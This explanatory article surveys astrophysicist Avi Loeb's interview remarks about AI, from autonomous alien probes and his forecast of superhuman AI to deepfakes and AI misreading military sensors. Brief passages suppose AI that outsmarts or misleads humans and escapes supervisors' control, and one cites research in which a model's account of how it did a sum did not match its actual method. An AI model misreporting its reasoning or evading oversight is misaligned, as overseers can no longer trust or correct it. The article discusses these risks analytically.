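# Avi Loeb on artificial intelligence in interviews and podcasts

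## Who Avi Loeb is and why interviewers ask him about AI

Avi Loeb is an Israeli-American astrophysicist at Harvard University, best known to the public for arguing that some objects passing through the solar system may be pieces of alien technology. He has given a great many interviews on that subject since 2021, and in some of them he has also discussed artificial intelligence (AI), both as something an alien craft might carry and as something people are building on Earth. Most of what he has said about AI in interviews grew out of these conversations about aliens.

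Loeb earned his doctorate in plasma physics at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1986, turned to astrophysics at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and moved to Harvard in 1993. He chaired its astronomy department from 2011 to 2020 and founded the Black Hole Initiative, a research centre there, in 2016. The Associated Press (2026), in *Harvard professor with polarizing alien theories*, described him as a respected cosmologist who had written hundreds of papers, mostly on black holes and the birth of galaxies, before his claims about aliens made him famous. He is a physicist with a large audience, not an AI researcher, so his opinions about how AI systems will behave should be judged by the arguments he gives for them.

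Two popular books brought him that audience. *Extraterrestrial* (2021) combines memoir with an argument that the first object known to have come from outside the solar system was artificial. *Interstellar* (2023) covers the wider search for alien artefacts and humanity's future in space.

Between the two books, in July 2021, Loeb founded the Galileo Project, which looks for physical traces of alien technology instead of radio signals. Private donors gave it $1.8 million in its first year. Its members try to photograph unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP, the official US term for what most people call UFOs), study interstellar objects, and search for satellites that no human launched. In 2022 the project put its first set of instruments on the roof of the Harvard College Observatory, where machine-learning software separates birds, balloons, drones and aircraft from anything it cannot classify.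 The project uses AI as an ordinary laboratory tool, very different from the thinking machines that podcast hosts like to ask about.

Other scientists have challenged the project's best-known expedition. In 2023 Loeb's team dragged a magnetic sled over the seafloor off Papua New Guinea, looking for the remains of a 2014 meteor that he believed had come from another star. They brought up tiny metallic spheres, which Loeb suggested could be debris from an alien craft. The astrophysicist Patricio Gallardo found their composition consistent with coal ash, and Loeb responded with a chemical analysis that he said ruled it out. Loeb had chosen the search area partly from a seismic signal, which the seismologist Benjamin Fernando and his colleagues traced in 2024 to a truck driving past the sensor.

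### 'Oumuamua and the light sail

Robert Weryk, an astronomer working with the Pan-STARRS telescope in Hawaii, discovered 'Oumuamua on 19 October 2017. It had passed its closest point to the Sun about 40 days earlier and was already moving away. Astronomers could follow it for only a few weeks, and they saw it only as a point of light with no visible shape. All claims about its shape and composition are inferences from how that point brightened, faded and moved.

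Its brightness varied by a factor of about ten as it tumbled, roughly every eight hours. A body that shines only by reflected sunlight looks brighter when it turns a larger face towards the observer, so a tenfold range suggests something far longer or flatter than ordinary asteroids, like a cigar or a pancake. Its reflectivity is harder to determine. In the introduction to an early 2021 interview, *Astronomer Avi Loeb Says Aliens Have Visited, and He’s Not Kidding*, Scientific American described it as at least ten times as reflective as a typical space rock, which is a separate figure from the tenfold change in brightness. But a small bright object and a large dark one can reflect the same amount of light, and estimates from its spectrum gave a reflectivity of 6 to 10 percent, which is dark.

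The movement was the greater puzzle. In June 2018 astronomers reported that 'Oumuamua was leaving the solar system slightly faster than the Sun's gravity alone would allow. The extra push had changed its speed by only about 17 metres per second, compared with a top speed of nearly 88 kilometres per second, but the measurement was reliable. Comets routinely get such a push when sunlight warms their ice and gas jets off the surface. But nobody saw gas or dust around 'Oumuamua, and it had no tail.

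Late in 2018, Loeb and Shmuel Bialy, then a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, proposed that sunlight had caused 'Oumuamua's extra acceleration. Light exerts a small pressure on whatever it strikes. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, this pressure is about 4.5 millionths of a newton per square metre, while 'Oumuamua's extra acceleration, scaled to the same distance, was about 5 millionths of a metre per second squared. Dividing the pressure by the acceleration gives a mass of roughly one kilogram per square metre of surface, or two for a perfect mirror. At the density of rock, a sheet with that mass would be no more than about a millimetre thick. No natural process is known to make such sheets a hundred metres across. Engineers have drawn up plans for them, called light sails, and Loeb suggested that 'Oumuamua might be one, perhaps a derelict.

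Loeb already had light sails in mind as an adviser to Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send laser-driven sails to nearby stars. He had recommended the concept to its funder, the investor Yuri Milner. When Scientific American asked whether this had biased him, Loeb conceded that his idea came from that work, but said that searches always start from technology the searchers know, as the hunt for alien radio signals did. This is a fair defence of how he got the idea, but it doesn't make the idea more probable.

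Most astronomers rejected the proposal, and by mid-2019 the prevailing view was that 'Oumuamua was natural. Critics pointed out that a tumbling sail would keep turning its edge to the Sun, so sunlight could not push it steadily. Others argued that enough gas to explain the acceleration could have escaped without telescopes detecting it. One reassessment gave Loeb's side some support on this point, finding that gas jets strong enough to cause the acceleration would have spun an elongated body until it broke apart. In 2021 Alan Jackson and Steven Desch of Arizona State University suggested that the gas was nitrogen from a chip of ice knocked off a Pluto-like planet, and in 2023 another team suggested hydrogen trapped in water ice and released by warming. Either gas would have been very hard to see. Neither account has been confirmed, and neither is likely to be, because the object is long out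 of range. Most specialists think an unfamiliar kind of ice is a much smaller assumption than an unknown civilisation.

Loeb's reply to them has two parts, and the second is stronger. He told Scientific American that about half of the galaxy's Sun-like stars have a planet of roughly the Earth's size at a similar distance, so with billions of rolls of the dice, humans are very unlikely to be alone. But nobody knows how likely life is to start on a suitable planet, let alone to build spacecraft, and even if the galaxy were full of life, that would not settle what 'Oumuamua was. He also proposed a test. If 'Oumuamua belonged to a population of objects on random paths, he said, the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should find about one a month, and astronomers could then photograph the next ones on the way in. That rate is a real prediction, but a population of natural fragments could produce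 it just as well, so astronomers could tell a sail from a piece of ice only from the close-up pictures.

Loeb and his critics also quarrel about conduct. Desch told the Associated Press that Loeb reaches wild conclusions by flawed methods, and other astronomers complain that he takes claims to the public before peer review. The light-sail paper did appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Loeb says that his critics lack imagination, and in 2021 he called the most vocal of them "relatively mediocre scientists". He also said that the young researchers who had worked with him on the subject had stopped because they feared they would not find jobs. Despite these disputes, he has led a scientific advisory council on UAP for the White House since 2026.

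### 3I/ATLAS

A survey telescope in Chile detected the third known interstellar object, 3I/ATLAS, on 1 July 2025, and Loeb soon suggested that it too might be technology. He noted that its orbit lay within five degrees of the plane of the Earth's orbit and put the odds of that at 0.2 percent. The figure is right for a randomly tilted orbit, but he chose the feature after seeing the object, and any comet has enough features for a few to look improbable. 3I/ATLAS also had a cloud of gas and dust around it, as comets do, and NASA identified it as one. Loeb later said that it was "most likely" a comet but did not rule out technology. Findings from 2026 make it a more unusual comet but give no more reason to think it is a machine. Howlett (2026) reported in *Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS is almost as old as the universe itself* that a study in *Nature* had used carbon isotopes to estimate its age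 at up to 12 billion years. The solar system is 4.5 billion years old. About one in a hundred hydrogen atoms in the comet's water is deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, which is some sixty times the share in the Earth's oceans and a sign of formation in great cold. *High water D/H ratio of the interstellar object 3I/ATLAS* (2026) links that excess to a birthplace poor in elements heavier than helium, as one would expect early in the galaxy's history. *JWST/MIRI Finds ISM-like Amorphous Silicates in Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS* (2026) reports that its dust resembles the glassy grains found between the stars.

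### How AI enters the conversation

When a guest says that a passing object may be a machine, the natural next question is what controls it. At 'Oumuamua's interstellar speed of about 26 kilometres per second, a trip from the Sun to Vega, 25 light-years away, would take nearly 300,000 years. That seems to rule out both a crew and steering from home. In the podcasts, Loeb's answer is an AI probe, an uncrewed craft that decides what to do without instructions from its senders.

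This answer goes well beyond the case he made in print. A light sail is a sheet of material that sunlight would push even if it were derelict and had no controller. Even on Loeb's reading, the object's brightness and acceleration are evidence about its shape and mass, not about whether it carried a computer. A listener could therefore accept the whole light-sail argument and still have no evidence for alien AI.

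Astronomers have searched the comet 3I/ATLAS for transmissions, which a working probe might send. Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues (2025), in *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope*, pointed a 100-metre dish at the comet on 18 December 2025, the day before it came closest to the Earth. They alternated between the comet and empty sky to rule out signals that persisted when the dish pointed away, since those must come from elsewhere. Of 471,198 candidate signals, nine passed this filter, and all nine turned out to be human interference. In the bands it covered, the search would have detected a steady narrowband transmitter of a tenth of a watt, which is weaker than a mobile phone. It could not have detected a probe that was silent or transmitted only occasionally. The team wrote that there is currently no evidence that interstellar objects are anything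 but natural, though they thought the few known ones were worth checking.

Loeb's interviewers had their own interest in AI, so conversations about alien machines moved easily to machines on Earth. Lex Fridman, who recorded a long conversation with Loeb around the publication of *Extraterrestrial*, had worked on machine learning and self-driving cars before his podcast made him famous. The Future of Life Institute, which also interviewed Loeb in 2021, is a nonprofit concerned largely with AI risk, the possibility that AI systems cause serious harm, up to human extinction, through misuse or by acting against human interests.

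Print journalists have shown less interest in the connection. The long interview with Scientific American covers 'Oumuamua, the habits of academic science and Loeb's reasons for courting publicity, but does not mention AI. The Associated Press profile is chiefly about his White House appointment and the objections to it. IBTimes UK (2026) came closest to the subject in *Humans May Be 'Autonomous Probes' Created by Aliens, Avi Loeb Claims*, which reported his suggestion that humans might be probes that aliens built using advanced synthetic biology. For Loeb, then, an autonomous probe need not be electronic. His suggestion fits poorly with the fossil and genetic evidence that people share their ancestry with the rest of life on Earth.

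### The interviews as a record

Loeb told Scientific American in early 2021 that he had about 100 podcast interviews to do in the next few weeks. He had already recorded conversations with Fridman and with Joe Rogan, whose podcast is among the most popular in the world, and was getting up in the small hours for British breakfast television. A person who answers similar questions a hundred times will repeat himself and will sometimes put a point more strongly than he would in writing. A point that Loeb makes to several hosts over several years is therefore much better evidence of a settled view than one striking sentence from a single podcast.

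The written versions of these conversations also differ in quality. Scientific American published its own transcript and labelled it as edited, so it can be quoted as the published interview, though someone may have shortened or tidied what Loeb said. Some podcast publishers issue transcripts, but for other podcasts the only text is automatic captions, which can garble a name like 'Oumuamua, lose a "not", or run the host's words into the guest's. The last of these errors matters most when the subject is AI, because a host with strong opinions about it may put a claim to Loeb that he only half accepts. Words taken from automatic captions need checking against the recording before they are quoted, and without that check a paraphrase is safer.

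## The 2021 podcasts: AI as the controller of alien probes

In his 2021 podcasts, Loeb talked about AI mostly as equipment that a civilisation would put aboard a spacecraft its members could neither ride in nor steer. He had applied the idea to human spacecraft before alien ones. He thought people should send machines because human bodies do badly in space. He expected aliens to send thinking machines because signals take so long to travel between stars.

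### The Lex Fridman episode

The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Avi Loeb* (2021), episode 154, came out on 13 January 2021 and runs for more than two and a half hours. AI comes up early, when Loeb discusses saving life on Earth from extinction. He said that everything alive is on one planet, which an asteroid could strike and which the Sun will make uninhabitable within a billion years. He compared this to the Bible before printing, when each handwritten copy was precious because there were so few. Losing one mattered much less once presses had made many. He argued that copies of earthly life on other planets would give the same protection.

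Loeb's version of Noah's ark carries animals' genetic information instead of live animals. It stores this information on a computer with AI and a 3D printer, and builds living things from the raw materials of another planet. In his *Scientific American* essay "Noah's Spaceship", the craft is a CubeSat, a small satellite built from ten-centimetre cubes. The printer is the hardest part of this plan. Producing an elephant from a DNA sequence requires an egg cell and a mother to carry the embryo, and nobody knows how to print either. When researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with a synthetic genome in 2010, they had to put the genome into an existing cell.

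He had made a similar proposal to journalists at Harvard's Nieman Foundation, in a talk that Nieman Reports published. He said twice that humanity could send out robots with AI and 3D printers. Robots should go first, he argued, because cosmic rays on Mars would damage one in ten of a settler's brain cells within a year. He also asked whether humans might find such robots coming towards them. The magazine dates the talk only to "the spring", but his remarks place it in 2019. He said that the results of the last US presidential election had travelled halfway to Proxima Centauri, which is 4.24 light years away, and that astronomers had traced gold to colliding neutron stars two years before, which they did in 2017.

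Fridman also asked whether consciousness is likely to be common among alien life. Loeb tied it to technology. He said conscious beings can build machines that carry them off their planet, but they also build the means of destroying themselves, so animals like crocodiles may be more common in the galaxy than engineers. The engineers would still be easier to find, because they change their surroundings more. His answer concerns living creatures and does not settle whether a machine could be conscious or whether a probe would need to be. A later remark, that consciousness might be holding humans back, sounds like Fridman's, but the automatic transcript doesn't name the speakers, so the remark can't be reliably attributed to Loeb.

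Loeb guessed on the Lex Fridman Podcast that 'Oumuamua might have been a buoy in a navigation grid, a relay station for messages, a probe, or a piece of something larger that had broken up. Of these, only a probe would have many decisions to make. He also said that a craft like those humans have already launched would be reaching the nearest star today if it had set out when the first humans left Africa.

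### The signal-delay argument

The Future of Life Institute published two interviews with Loeb on 9 July 2021, both by its podcast host, Lucas Perry. Perry recorded the longer one, *Avi Loeb on ‘Oumuamua, Aliens, Space Archeology, Great Filters, and Superstructures*, first. After US intelligence officials released a report on 144 UAP incidents, he interviewed Loeb again for the shorter *Avi Loeb on UFOs and if they’re Alien in Origin*, in which Loeb set out his case for AI probes.

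Perry had suggested that alien visitors might know enough about human sensors to avoid them, which would explain why billions of phone cameras had produced no good picture. Loeb replied that he would guess the objects were equipped with AI. He said a signal takes about four years to reach even the nearest star and tens of thousands of years to reach the end of the galaxy. A probe would wait far too long for instructions, so its senders would give it its own intelligence. He said a civilisation a century ahead of humans could have built such a machine, since humans "already almost have such systems". He added that it "could outsmart us" and that people might need their own AI to interpret what it did, much as parents ask their children to explain things on the internet.

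The distances involved support the first part of this. Proxima Centauri is about 40 trillion kilometres away. Voyager 1, which was launched in 1977 and is now leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres per second, would need some 75,000 years to travel that far. A question sent home from a craft there would take about 8.5 years to be answered, even if the senders replied at once, and nobody can steer a craft with that delay. A radio signal takes only 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, but even that is long enough that NASA's rovers find their own way around rocks.

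A probe can still report home despite the communication delay, although it cannot wait for orders. Loeb relied on this idea in the same interview when he suggested that 'Oumuamua might be a receiver, passing through to collect data from probes that someone had scattered on the planets near the Sun.

### From autonomy to superior intelligence

Loeb's argument goes further than the delay justifies, because a probe that must act alone need not be smarter than people. Voyager 1 is now about a light-day away, so its controllers wait about two days for the answer to a command. Its computers date from the 1970s and have less than a tenth of a megabyte of memory in total, but they can detect many faults and put the craft into a safe state without help.

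Breakthrough Starshot, the light-sail project that Loeb advises, is an even better example. He told the Nieman audience that the craft would carry about a gram of equipment at a fifth of the speed of light and photograph a planet of Proxima Centauri. It would arrive after about 21 years. The planet orbits its star at a twentieth of the Earth's distance from the Sun, so the craft would cross the full width of the orbit in about four minutes. An order from Earth would take more than four years to arrive, so the craft would have to find the planet and point its camera unaided. This takes a good program, but nothing close to human intelligence.

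The intelligence a probe needs depends on its job. Watching an unfamiliar technological species, deciding what matters and staying out of sight would take a great deal of intelligence, and that is roughly the job Loeb imagines for UAP. But that job is his own assumption, and he infers the intelligence from it. He has a stronger argument from the age of stars. He told the Future of Life Institute that most stars formed billions of years before the Sun, so other civilisations could have had a long head start. If they exist and build machines, it is reasonable to expect some of those machines to be very advanced.

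He also said that equipment run by AI might survive for billions of years, long after its makers had died. Intelligence alone would not keep a probe running that long. Voyager 1 runs on plutonium-238, which has a half-life of 88 years, so its supply would halve more than 850 times during a 75,000-year journey. A lasting probe would have to lie dormant between stars and wake in sunlight, or repair and copy itself using material it found along the way. Loeb mentioned self-copying craft, known as von Neumann machines after the mathematician who worked out their theory. An AI could manage the copying, but self-copying does not require intelligence, since bacteria do it without any.

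Loeb said that very clever probes might act so subtly that people would hardly notice them. This makes the idea hard to test, because a lack of clear pictures is then just what one should expect. He had a plainer answer to Perry's question about phones, which is that their lenses are too small. A lens a few millimetres wide cannot pick out details finer than about 20 centimetres from a kilometre away, so an object a metre across is a smudge. A telescope with a one-metre mirror could show features of about a millimetre at that distance. If the lens is the problem, good telescopes should soon produce sharp pictures. But a probe that can dodge a phone can presumably dodge a telescope too, so if the pictures never come, Loeb could still attribute their absence to the probes' subtlety.

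His proposal to use human AI as an interpreter also has a gap. Children can explain the internet because they have spent years on it. Machine-learning systems also learn from examples, but nobody has examples of alien behaviour with known meanings. The Galileo Project's software can flag an object it fails to classify, but this shows only that the object is unfamiliar. A machine able to outsmart people might well mislead their software too.

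### Whether intelligent machines would be peaceful

Loeb accepted that it would take a while to work out what such machines wanted, but he leaned towards optimism. He told the Future of Life Institute that intelligent humans are "not aggressive" and do not often get into violent confrontations. He added that nations that traded with each other have done much better than nations that fought, so a truly intelligent species might prefer benefiting from humans to killing them.

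The philosopher Nick Bostrom had given a reason to doubt the first of these points in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at finding ways to reach one's goals, so a more intelligent agent gets better at pursuing what it wants without necessarily wanting anything kinder. A machine that surveys planets could be as intelligent as one that clears them for settlers. Some philosophers disagree, holding that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. If Bostrom is right, an alien machine would not necessarily be hostile, but its intelligence alone would be no reason to think it peaceful. Loeb himself comes close to this view when he says that the machines would act on their creators' blueprint, since the blueprint would then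 determine whether they were peaceful.

He was also much less hopeful in the longer interview, which came out on the same day as the other. Perry asked whether advanced civilisations might converge on ethics and kindness. Loeb answered that it depends on which values survive, and that in human history the more aggressive and less ethical cultures often survived because they could destroy the others. He advised humanity not to broadcast much until it knows whether it has neighbours. The pessimistic answer has the better argument, because natural selection could apply to aliens as well as to humans, and the peaceful habits of clever people may be peculiar to our own social species.

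When Perry pressed him, Loeb defined intelligence as cooperation in sharing knowledge based on evidence. By this definition, intelligent beings are peaceful. But a probe that could outsmart people is intelligent in the ordinary sense of being capable, and a hostile machine could be very capable. The trade argument does not depend on Loeb's definition, but trade makes sense only when each side has something the other wants and taking it by force would be harder than trading for it. Loeb thinks it presumptuous to assume that aliens would find humans interesting, so it is unclear what humans could offer them.

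Loeb's practical advice was more cautious than his hopes. He said people should watch what an alien object does, what information it seeks and how it responds to them before they engage with it, because the Trojan horse looked innocent to the citizens of Troy. He wanted humanity to respond jointly through an international organisation, perhaps linked to the United Nations, because a country that responded on its own could endanger everyone. Physicists would study the objects and policymakers would decide how to deal with them. He did not mention AI specialists, although he had just described the objects as thinking machines.

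### Extinction and the advisory body

The longer interview also covers the "great filter", whatever stops most planets from producing a civilisation that lasts and spreads. Loeb thought the most likely filter was self-destruction. He reasoned that a randomly chosen day in a person's life is very unlikely to be the first, and that humanity is likewise unlikely to be at the start of a long technological history. Since humanity has had advanced technology for about a century, he concluded that it probably has only a few centuries left.

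The reasoning assumes that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in a civilisation's lifetime, so the chance that the whole lifetime is at least N times its current age is 1/N. A civilisation 100 years old would have an even chance of lasting another century and one chance in 10,000 of reaching a million years. But the result depends heavily on the starting date. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so the same formula gives the species an even chance of lasting another 300,000 years. Perry compared Loeb's reasoning to the doomsday argument, which attempts to predict human extinction from statistics alone. Loeb preferred to call it risk assessment, and said that people who recognise a danger can still avoid it.

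The dangers Loeb had in mind were climate change and nuclear weapons. When Perry named AI, nuclear weapons and synthetic biology as existential risks of this century, Loeb talked about international cooperation and vaccines. Perry then asked about a 2020 article in which Loeb had called for an elite scientific body to advise on global catastrophes. Loeb's examples were pandemics, solar storms and asteroids. He mentioned AI in neither answer. In these interviews Loeb describes AI as something that might outlive a civilisation, but does not consider whether AI might destroy it.

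Loeb did suggest one use for AI on Earth, which was to test moral rules. A computer could simulate a large population living by different principles to find out which ones produced a stable society. Perry objected that someone would still have to decide what counts as success. Loeb chose the survival of the human species, with happiness second. By that standard, a cruel society that lasted would rank above a kind one that did not, so the simulation could not replace the moral judgement Perry was asking about.

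### The "within a decade" forecast

In the shorter interview, Loeb also said of AI systems on Earth that "within a decade they will be more intelligent than people", meaning by July 2031. This was a bold prediction more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. In the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, run by the research group AI Impacts, machine-learning researchers' combined answers put the chance of machines outdoing humans at every task by 2059 at 50%.

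A little over half of Loeb's decade has passed, and AI is already ahead of humans in some demanding fields. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), Microsoft AI reported that its system correctly diagnosed about 85 percent of very hard published cases, compared with about 20 percent for physicians working without colleagues or reference books. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the strongest school pupils. By late 2026, AI was solving problems that professional mathematicians had not solved.

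Loeb did not say what he meant by "more intelligent". His prediction came true years early if he meant better than most experts at several kinds of hard problem, but it is still open if he meant better at everything, with more than four years of his decade left.

Loeb also used the forecast as a premise in his argument about probes, reasoning that older civilisations must have already done what humans were about to do. Progress since 2021 strengthens that premise, because it now seems that a species can build very capable AI within about a century of its first electronic computers. This makes an intelligent probe more plausible as a design, but no more likely to have come here. The best models of 2026 run in data centres far too large for a small spacecraft, but the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a compact and capable mind is clearly possible.

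## Interviews from 2023 to 2026: AI built on Earth

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, podcast hosts began asking Loeb about the AI that people were using as well as the kind an alien probe might carry. The Singularity Lab's *AVI LOEB talks Technological Singularity, The Future of AI, Chat GPT*, a 78-minute conversation released on 6 June 2023, was about the technological singularity, the supposed point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. The Afraid of Nothing Podcast's *Afraid of New Jersey Drones, Alien Intelligence and The Big Bang Origin*, released on 26 December 2024, covered AI in the next decade and the drones people were reporting over New Jersey that winter.

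In late October 2025 Loeb returned to Joe Rogan's podcast for episode 2401. The transcript in Speak's *#2401* begins with his argument that unlikely dangers from interstellar objects should be taken seriously. Israeli intelligence, he said, had dismissed warning signs before the attack of 7 October 2023 because its analysts had a theory that Hamas would do nothing. He also cited Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists deserves attention because so much depends on it. Loeb had written to the United Nations proposing a plan to monitor interstellar objects because he thought alien technology with some intelligence in it, unlike a rock, might not follow a predictable path.

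A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, which would justify some effort to prevent it. But anyone can invent million-to-one disasters, so this argument is useful only when there is evidence for the probability. Loeb has little such evidence for interstellar objects. The argument works better for AI because AI systems exist, companies keep making them more capable, and researchers can test how they behave.

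### Whether AI is an alien intelligence

Loeb compared AI with alien minds most directly in *The Harvard Astrophysicist Searching for Extraterrestrial Life* (Jekielek, 2026), an interview with Jan Jekielek of The Epoch Times published on 12 March 2026. He said that one might call AI "a form of alien intelligence" because it is made of silicon chips rather than flesh and blood, and that thinking of it as similar to people was like putting lipstick on a pig. But he thought a truly alien intelligence could teach people much more, because developers have trained every AI system on experience from Earth, while aliens might have learned from the far larger territory beyond it.

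The material a mind runs on is a weak reason to call it alien, since a pocket calculator is also made of silicon. What a system has learned matters more, and today's language models have learned mostly from people. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing, then adjust it using problems with checkable solutions and human judgements of its answers. Along the way, the model picks up human languages, facts, jokes and prejudices, none of which an alien that had never met people would have.

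A better argument for the comparison, which Loeb did not make, is that a model can produce human-sounding text by a process quite unlike human thought. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network approximated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. That explanation came from human writing, unlike the method the model had used.

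Loeb's point about training data is strongest for biology. All known life on Earth shares a common ancestry, so a single unrelated organism could teach biologists things that no amount of data from Earth could. The point is weaker for physics, since Loeb told another interviewer that the laws of physics apply everywhere, as far as anyone knows. Mathematics can be learned without leaving Earth. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess using only the rules and games against itself, and beat Stockfish, the leading chess program. Training on Earth limits what an AI system can know about other places much more than it limits how well the system can reason.

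Neither Jekielek nor Brian Keating, a cosmologist who interviewed Loeb three months later, asked whether a machine could be conscious or have free will. But while complaining to Keating about films that break the laws of physics, Loeb said that atoms have no free will, since anyone who found one disobeying quantum mechanics would win a Nobel Prize. He was not offering a theory of the mind, but brains and chips both consist of atoms, so his remark gives no reason to think that people have a freedom machines must lack.

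### The dangers he names

The AI danger Loeb described to Jekielek had already affected him. Someone had used AI to make fake videos with his face and voice. An 82-year-old woman came to his office and said she had loved one of the videos and told all her friends about it, but one of them told her it was fake. Loeb expects AI to flood people with misinformation and recommends going to primary sources. He started his own social media channels for this purpose, and his YouTube channel had more than half a million views after a month.

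An official channel helps people who already doubt a video and want to check it. It helps much less with someone like Loeb's visitor, who had no doubts until a friend raised them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also treated fake content as a present harm to individuals, but found limited evidence about how far it sways public opinion. The report also warned that moderately skilled people can usually get around watermarks, the hidden signals meant to identify AI-made material. This supports Loeb's advice to check the source, because people cannot yet rely on labels to identify fakes.

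AI can also misinform without anyone intending it. Speak, a transcription service, published an automatic summary of the Rogan episode that explains the phrase "has joined the group" and never mentions Loeb or space.

Loeb is enthusiastic about AI as a research assistant. He told Jekielek that an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, had answered a question about a NASA dataset in ten minutes, while an undergraduate had taken a week to do the same task six years earlier. This is one anecdote, and he didn't say how anyone had checked the answer, but it fits his view that agents will speed up science and can already do some work more effectively than students. He didn't discuss how students would learn to do research if agents took over their tasks.

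In his last question, Jekielek pointed out that human societies have usually fared badly when they met more advanced ones. Loeb replied that he was an optimist, partly because hope can be self-fulfilling, but that people should also prepare for the worst. He later told Keating that another reason for calm is that any aliens already here have had many chances to kill people and have not done so.

Neither reason offers much comfort about AI built on Earth. Hope might improve a first meeting between strangers, but it will not correct a badly trained machine, and a new AI system has no long record of leaving people alone. Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that basically nobody could control a person who thought and acted a thousand times faster than they did. At that speed, waiting one minute for a human reply would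 be like waiting almost 17 hours. Loeb had argued in 2021 that a probe light years from home could not wait for orders, and on Aguirre's account, a fast enough AI would have the same problem even in the same room as its supervisors.

Some computer scientists think such fears get too much attention. Cal Newport argued in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026) that the heads of AI companies are misleading people with their warnings of catastrophe. He may be right about their messaging, but Aguirre's argument depends on how fast and how independent future systems become, not on anyone's motives.

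### How AI could misread military sensors

*The Crisis of Perception*, an episode of The Focus, covered UAP, AI and war. SAGE International, the Adelaide organisation that produces the podcast, advertised the episode by asking whether AI errors such as false positives, hallucinations and misinterpreted sensor data could set off a crisis between nuclear powers. The question is the show's wording and should not be quoted as Loeb's own warning.

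Such a crisis could begin when a satellite records a flash of heat and software labels it a missile launch. If a language model then summarises the data, it may hallucinate, adding a plausible detail that no sensor recorded. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so commanders have only minutes to check the warning. They might put their own forces on alert as a precaution. The other country could detect the alert and mistake it for preparation to attack.

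Even very accurate software would raise false alarms, because real attacks are rare. If it examined ten million harmless events a year and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would raise about ten false alarms a year, and in a year without an attack every alarm would be false.

Something similar happened before modern AI, on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov could overrule the system because he had a reason to doubt it and time to think, and faster software could reduce that time.

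Loeb's comments on sensors in other interviews help explain how such errors arise. In Modern CTO's *Hunting for Alien Technology with Avi Loeb, Harvard Astrophysicist*, recorded in the summer of 2026, he described dark objects that astronomers had seen over Ukraine. They estimated that the objects were ten kilometres away, which implied speeds of more than ten kilometres per second. A camera measures only how quickly something crosses its field of view, and astronomers multiply that rate by the distance to get the speed. Loeb said that if the objects were one kilometre away, they were moving at about the speed of an artillery shell, which would be expected in a war zone.

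He told Jekielek about a different kind of error. In January 2025 the Minor Planet Center, which catalogues asteroids, listed a new one that turned out to be the Tesla car SpaceX had launched in 2018. Loeb said that experts who have studied only rocks will mistake other objects for rocks, and that they need a broader training set, just as AI systems do. Limited training data is a problem for military AI, because nobody has recordings of a nuclear war to train it on. Developers have to use simulations and tests, which may leave out the unusual event that causes the next false alarm.

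His remedy is to observe the same object from several places. The Galileo Project's stations near Las Vegas are about ten kilometres apart, and he told Modern CTO that the project could now measure distances to within one percent. For an object ten kilometres away, that requires measuring the angle between the two lines of sight to about half a degree, which ordinary cameras can easily do. This would prevent mistakes like the one over Ukraine, but nobody can tell who sent an object, or why, just from knowing exactly where it is and how fast it moves.

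Loeb also argues that science should trust instruments over witnesses, because people are poor detectors. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a sensor warning of a missile attack was false. His case does not refute Loeb, since Petrov was questioning a sensor reading rather than reporting something he had seen, but it does mean that better sensors cannot replace people who understand how sensors fail.

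### AI built from biology

In mid-June 2026, on Into the Impossible's *Is the White House's New UAP Council a Game Changer for Disclosure?*, Loeb told Keating that an alien visitor might be a product of synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, rather than a natural creature or a metal robot. He thought AI built from biology would be "far better" than today's AI, which runs on silicon chips, because the human brain uses only 20 watts.

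The brain is impressively efficient, but its advantage over AI is smaller than it looks. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can draw 700 watts, as much as 35 brains, but it can serve many people at once. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for 43 seconds. AI may already use less energy than a brain to answer a question that takes a person ten minutes. Training a large model takes far more energy than a brain uses while growing up, but developers can then copy the trained model as often as they like, which nobody can do with an educated brain.

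Engineers have taken the first steps towards what Loeb describes. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 living brain cells on a chip had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. The cells are very far from being a mind, and they need warmth and a constant supply of nutrients. If such systems ever became intelligent, the question of machine consciousness would be harder to avoid. Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that silicon can be conscious because it isn't alive, and that objection would not apply to an AI made of neurons.

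Keating asked why aliens would send something biological when they could send AI. Loeb answered that humans may build AI from silicon only because they are not advanced enough. He suggested that the most advanced technology might copy itself from the raw materials of a rocky planet, as living things already do. Biology does have an advantage in copying itself, since a bacterium can build another from simple chemicals, whereas an advanced chip requires factories and suppliers in many countries. But cosmic rays damage DNA, and a dormant cell cannot repair itself, so a living probe would need heavy shielding or some way to keep its repair systems running for thousands of years.

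It would also be hard to tell a designed organism from an evolved one. Loeb told Keating that one test for common ancestry would be whether an organism's DNA twists to the right, as DNA on Earth normally does. He said unrelated life with the same building blocks would have an even chance of twisting the same way. By his figures, a match would only double the odds that the two kinds of life were related, and it would not show that either was designed.

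### The White House council

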